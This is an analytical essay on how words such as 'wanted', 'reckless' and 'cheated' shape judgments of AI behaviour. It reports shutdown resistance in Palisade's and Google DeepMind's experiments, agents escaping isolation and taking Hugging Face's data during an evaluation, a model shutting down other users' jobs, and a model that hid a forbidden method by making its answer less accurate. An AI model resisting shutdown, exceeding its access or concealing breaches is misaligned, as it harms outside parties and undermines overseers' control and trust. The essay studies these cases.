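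### What wording does to readers

Experiments on wording have mostly measured whom readers hold responsible. In the first study of *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), 127 people read about an AI system that made art. Those who rated the system above the median for human-likeness put its responsibility at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for the rest. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers then randomly assigned 320 people to read about either an artist using software called ImageBrush or an artist collaborating with SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans" new works.

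Readers of the SARA version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created it, and less to the artist. Judging from the test statistics, each difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. (For the AI's responsibility, the published p-value of 0.0004 does not match the test statistic, which gives about 0.005.) Human-like language therefore shifted responsibility from the person using the system to the person who built it.

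But the two stories also differed in their facts, since the artist planned the work in one and the network planned it in the other. Readers who held the artist less responsible may have drawn a sensible conclusion from that difference. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the AI's behaviour.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to changing only the wording. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

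| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Average blame on the company hardly differed, and it was slightly higher when the AI was the agent, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor had predicted. They still report that agent wording reduced blame on the company, based on a regression model that included the students' experience with AI. The effect of wording in that model depends on experience, so the coefficient they cite describes students at one level of experience, not the whole group. They also found that agent wording raised the AI's share of responsibility only among less experienced students. The stories also differed slightly in content, because only the agent version mentions an error. These results justify further study, but they do not establish that a motive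 word in an incident report would lead readers to excuse the company.

In two related studies that Petersen and Almor summarise, factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when a text named it Paul and described it as waiting patiently, but technology students did not.

### One robot, three explanations

To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to keep the behaviour the same. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for doing this. A simulated robot on wheels drives to a shelf in a bookshop or a piece of furniture in a small house. A language model explains its movements in terms of beliefs and intentions (mentalistic), purposes and functions (teleological), or physical operations (mechanistic). The researchers plan to show people videos of the robot with different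 explanations or none, and compare the mental states viewers ascribe to it.

The platform has not yet produced any findings about people, because the published results are sample conversations with the robot and nobody has reported a study with participants. The samples show that the vocabularies are hard to keep apart, since one mechanistic explanation begins, "My goal is to arrive at the current target location". The most technical-sounding explanation is apparently wrong. It gives the robot's velocity command as −1.56 and −1.59, which are the coordinates of the shelf the robot was driving to.

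The language model that chooses the robot's actions also receives the style of explanation as an input, so changing the style might also change what the robot does. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same recording of the robot for all three explanations.

The robot's software stores "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" as data. A desire, for example, is a record with a name, a desired state, a priority and an origin. Pisaneschi and colleagues say they are not claiming the robot has mental states, but McDermott would still have told them to choose other names. Pisaneschi and colleagues also ask which explanations help people predict behaviour and which only increase trust. To test this, an experimenter could show viewers the recording with one of the explanations, ask them where the robot will go if someone blocks the aisle, and count the correct answers.

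## When "it wanted to finish" is shorthand and when it is a claim

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert 200 files to a new format and to spend no more than $50 on computing. The agent converts every file and spends $400. A colleague who explains, "It wanted to finish," could mean any of four things.

| What she might mean | What would refute it | The same claim without "want" |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: the agent worked until the job was done | A log showing that it stopped earlier | "It converted all 200 files and spent $400" |
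| Prediction: it would have found another method if this one had failed, and would stop after the last file | It gives up or repeats itself when the converter breaks, or carries on when no files are left | "When one method fails it switches to another that converts the files, and it stops when none are left" |
| Internal state: something in the network represents the finished job and drove the spending | Suppressing that state leaves the spending unchanged | "A state representing the finished job made it more likely to keep spending" |
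| Felt urge, or a basis for blame | For the urge, no agreed test; for blame, evidence that the agent could not have understood or followed the limit | None |

Rewriting the summary without "wanted" loses nothing and adds a figure for the cost. The prediction goes well beyond the summary. A simple script that works down a list of files and pays whatever the server charges would also have finished and overspent, but it would not look for another converter if the first one broke. "Wanted" is convenient for the prediction because it covers methods nobody has thought of. The longer sentence covers them too, and its only disadvantage is its length.

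Dennett recognised that evidence for the prediction does not establish the internal state. If researchers find such a state, the replacement wording is safer than "want", because even someone who thinks desires require feelings could accept it.

When Meek (2025) writes in *Computers that want things* that "AI doesn't want anything", he is talking about feeling. He contrasts the Go champion Lee Sedol, who wanted to play, with the program AlphaGo, which cared about the game no more than a rock would. One can agree with him and still say that AlphaGo wanted to win, meaning that it would respond to each new threat with moves that tended towards victory. *Is AI Sentient?*, by the blogger mvaleadvocate, infers from the July agents' persistence that something "gave success enough pull" to steer them, and concludes that such models do have feelings. But a state could exert that pull without being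 felt.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that what we should predict an AI will do depends on whether it really wants anything. If so, feeling should affect an agent's conduct in some way that nobody could predict from its record and internal states. A defender of this view would need to give an example.

Blame depends less on whether the agent has feelings, since people hold companies responsible too. The colleague's remark may also draw attention away from the user, who had the option of setting a spending cap that the agent could not exceed.

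"It wanted to finish" is harmless shorthand if the speaker would accept one of the plainer sentences instead and has evidence for that sentence. If the colleague adds, "so don't give it the bigger job", she is predicting how the agent would behave on that job, and one run is weak evidence for the prediction.

### Gowers's wants and Boudry's goals

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted then that AI had any. He now thinks that it does, if wants are defined as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" (quoted in Cheung, *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*), where the aims result from training. Gowers says that he does not mean felt urges.

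His definition doesn't require any particular internal state either, so it must be a summary or a prediction. It is closer to a prediction, because a summary of one act seldom makes it reasonable to ascribe an aim. Otherwise, it would be reasonable to say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is. Cheung compares the definition to the way people say that a cat scratching at a door "wants in", without asking what the cat feels. They could test that claim by opening the door. The reference to training adds a claim about where the aim came from, which researchers could check by comparing the model before and after that training.

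Gowers uses the definition in an argument about human extinction, which Cheung sets out as

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) · P(K | W) · P(W).

W is the claim that AI wants anything at all, K that it wants to kill us, and A that it is able to. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". The argument doesn't require AI to have feelings, since an AI whose behaviour steadily led towards killing people would be just as dangerous without them.

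Readers may mistakenly change the meaning of "wants" from one factor to the next. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI systems will have lasting aims that they carry from one task to another. Suppose also that they will want to kill us only if they have such aims, and that the chance in that case is 20%. The probability of K is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. In Gowers's broad sense of "wants", P(W) is 1, so P(K | W) must be 6%. Someone who took 100% from the broad sense and 20% from the narrower one would get 20%, more than three times too high. The argument stays within Gowers's definition only if P(K | W) is an estimate for everything that has wants in the broad sense, including an agent that wants only to pass a test. Once P(W) is close to 1, it barely affects the result, and the dispute is about the other two factors.

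Gowers cites the July incident and others like it as proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI systems are capable of the sort of wants that people had feared. The incident is good evidence of wants in his sense, because the agents kept changing methods when something blocked them. But many people worry about aims that outlast the task, and the July agents were all working on an evaluation or helping others with theirs. Their conduct is weak evidence of what the same model would pursue on an unrelated job.

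Cheung's explanation of the definition also reaches its conclusion too quickly. He writes that a model trained with a reward is built to be very good at getting it, and so wants it. As Turner argued, training can strengthen whatever behaviour earned reward without making the model pursue reward.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes the opposing view. In *What Does AI Want?*, he answers "nothing much" and blames the confusion on two meanings of "goal". He argues that evolved creatures have drives they cannot bargain away, which stay the same in every context and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, whereas digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. In his view, these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would sit idle for ever if nobody asked them anything.

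Boudry and Gowers could agree on everything that happened in July. Boudry would call a narrow target pursued in one setting a programmed goal, and Gowers would call it a want. They disagree about whether such targets will stay narrow. If a model pursued the same outcome across unrelated tasks, even against its instructions, that would be evidence against Boudry's view. The o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested showed some of this behaviour, since its beliefs about the scorer affected both whether it kept a promise and how it wrote a list.

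"Programmed" also describes what happened in July poorly. Nobody wrote code telling the agents to enter another company's systems, and their instructions did not allow it. If "programmed" includes everything a model learns in training, then Boudry's claim allows for almost any aim, including dangerous ones. His point about idle machines does not apply to over-pursuit, which begins after somebody has set a task.

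Boudry makes a similar argument about deception, drawing on biology. A moth whose wing patterns mislead predators counts as deceiving them, even though it doesn't know it, because its genes benefit. A language model in use has no such stake, so it only appears to deceive. This criterion works less well for people. A man who lies on his deathbed to protect a stranger still deceives his listeners, even though the lie does nothing for his survival or his genes.

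The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, has defended talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that its members assume there is no other way to make sense of the behaviour. He is right that there are other ways, but he would have to compare their predictions with those based on motives to show that they are better.

### Two motives for resisting shutdown

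Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models, while working on maths problems, interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. An observer could say that the models wanted to survive, or that they wanted to finish the problems, which they couldn't do once shut down.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) summarises Palisade's fuller study of thirteen models. Partway through a series of problems, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

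Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar environment to find out why. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions. The model had to submit answers to all the problems at the end, so a shutdown partway through would stop it from completing the task.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
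|---|---:|
| Shutdown notice arrives mid-task without warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible notice and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions add that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Instructions also state that shutdown means wiping the model and replacing it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

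Google DeepMind counted Gemini as complying only in the 7% of runs where it immediately requested the next problem. Anything else counted as non-compliance, including attempts to submit early or save the work, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93%.

The last row separates the two motives best. Let T be the value a model places on finishing, S the value it places on continuing to exist, and O the weight it gives to the shutdown request. It should resist in the middle of the task if

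T + S > O,

and after submitting its answers, when there is nothing left to finish, if

S > O.

Gemini often resisted in the middle of the task but never after finishing it. If the request carried the same weight both times, S must be smaller than O, and the wish to finish must explain the resistance mid-task. The threat of replacement should have increased S, but it made no difference once the instructions had increased O.

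S could still be greater than zero. Google DeepMind accepts that its results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, and that Gemini may have realised the threat wasn't real. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, we can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% under those exact conditions, with 95% confidence.

These results support "it wanted to finish" as a prediction. When the notice threatened the task, Gemini looked for other ways to submit its answers, and once it had submitted them, it let the shutdown happen. "It wanted to survive" fits the original act equally well, but an observer who believed that would have expected Gemini to resist the shutdown in the final condition.

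The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. A commenter on their post doubted that the version with a warning was ambiguous, and asked whether someone taking a maths quiz would hide their pen after being told to let anyone who asked take it. One of the researchers instead compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, and a player may well suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's chains of thought give this comparison some support. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, they included speculation about whether the notice was part of the real challenge.

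The increase from 84% to 100% has more than one possible cause. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown, so they also told it to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad credits the improvement to this explanation of how to comply, while Google DeepMind stresses the order of priority. Testing each addition separately would show how much each contributed.

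The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which is the hardest case for its account. In Palisade's study, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Adding that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered this only to 67%. Resistance fell to 2% when the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction". Asking Grok 4 to shut down after it had finished would help show whether it, too, mainly wanted to finish.

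Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task, so the two groups disagree less about the motive than their results suggest. The discussion under Google DeepMind's post was mostly about how reassuring this is. One commenter argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning in the way people fear, because shutdown gets in the way of nearly every task. One of the researchers replied that it matters whether a model takes its goal from the instructions or carries it into every situation. Developers can add a rule that shutdown comes first if the goal comes from the instructions, but that rule may fail if the model carries the goal everywhere. Another commenter suggested testing this by giving a model a goal through further training instead of instructions, then seeing whether it still accepts shutdown.

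### Words that bring in more than they seem to

A writer can avoid "want" and still ascribe a motive, for example by calling an action "reckless". A reckless driver knows about the danger and accepts it, while a careless one may not have noticed it. In the April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called some of the model's actions reckless, but explained in a footnote that the word generally implied nothing about the model's reasoning or its assessment of risk. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end one specific evaluation job, and it took down every similar job that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. The warnings show that the model had the information, but not that it weighed the danger.

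The system card for Claude Mythos 5 makes the stronger claim. It reports "reckless or destructive actions" and, based on interpretability analyses, adds that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Making that claim separately, with evidence, is reasonable. Anthropic's September assessment, however, defined recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, which investigators can measure without settling what the model was aware of. A reader who sees "reckless" without the footnote will probably assume awareness in both cases.

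"Cheated" implies that someone broke a rule, and usually that they knew the rule and hoped to gain by breaking it. The Mythos Preview system card describes a run in which the model accidentally found the exact answer to an estimation question through a method its instructions prohibited. That alone was hardly cheating. But instead of reporting this, the model worked on the question independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. This plan to hide the breach is much better evidence of cheating in the full sense. An investigator who only wants to count forbidden submissions can still call them cheating if the report states the rule and the counting method.

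"Tried" is also a claim about the outcome an action was for, though a less obvious one than "wanted". If a log shows forty requests that a server refused, the agent may have been trying to get in, or only to find out whether the server was running. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that the server is running. If the requests then stop, the agent was probably checking the server rather than trying to break in.

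People use "hyper-focused" for someone so absorbed in one thing that they fail to notice others. The chains of thought that OpenAI published in August don't fit this well. One agent had noticed the limit, since it wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before giving the goal of finding a solution as a reason to go on. Another wrote that the agents had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, away from the original task. OpenAI also observed that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group.

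Some writers reject "decided" altogether. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* says AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind". In a weak sense, anything that selects one option from several decides, and MacDermott and colleagues' formula adds up decisions of that kind. But most readers will take the word to mean that the agent considered its options and at some point settled on one. Investigators can look for that point by replaying a run from different places and estimating the probability of the act from each. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90% over a passage in which the agent compares its options, "decided" is a fair description. If it rises gradually over hundreds of steps, the agent drifted into the act, and it is misleading to report a moment of decision.

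### Five sentences rewritten

OpenAI's own accounts of the July incident differ widely in wording. OpenAI opens its technical report by stating that models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet", without giving a reason. In its statement of 21 July, it had called them "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". One could rewrite the 21 July description as: "About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved in the incident already had the correct answer, and many wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained it." This version loses the quick explanation but adds facts that make the behaviour much less puzzling. It leaves open whether the agents kept going because they expected the check.

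Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that its models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face. Fatimah drew "went rogue" from the same OpenAI announcement, which contains neither phrase. A more careful sentence would be: "OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, but agents running them did so, and some wrote beforehand that this might be outside their task." This is too long for a headline, but it separates the company's intentions from the agents' conduct, which was not accidental. It is still unclear whether the agents understood the harm to Hugging Face.

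TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the models "tried to steal information that would help them excel" on an important test. A writer could replace this with "Agents copied private data from Hugging Face without permission. For those that already had the correct answer, nothing they found there could raise their score." "Tried" suggests that the agents might have taken nothing, and "would help" presents a mistaken expectation as fact. The replacement gives no reason for the theft, but a writer could add that many agents expected a stricter scorer than the real one.

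Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had, in rare cases, worked around safety checks, and described these actions as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". If the reviewers' evidence was what the model did in those cases, they could have written: "These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. They helped with the user's task, and we found no other outcome that they served." That rate, which Anthropic also reported, allows for almost 1,000 cases in ten million completions. The new wording drops the claim about the model's aims, which makes it somewhat less reassuring. It also leaves open whether the model would have looked for another way around if the checks had held. The reviewers could test this by replaying some of the cases with the checks repaired.

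Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown as "a misguided attempt to complete what it perceives as the primary goal". A version that doesn't mention a goal would read: "Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in 93% of runs when an unexpected shutdown would have stopped it from submitting its answers, and in none when it had already submitted them." This is more precise and doesn't assume that Gemini misunderstood its priorities. But the percentages alone give a reader little reason to expect trouble from a different interruption, such as a colleague locking the file that the answers go into. The original sentence gives an engineer a reason to test that case before relying on the model, so the report should mention the goal here as well as the percentages.
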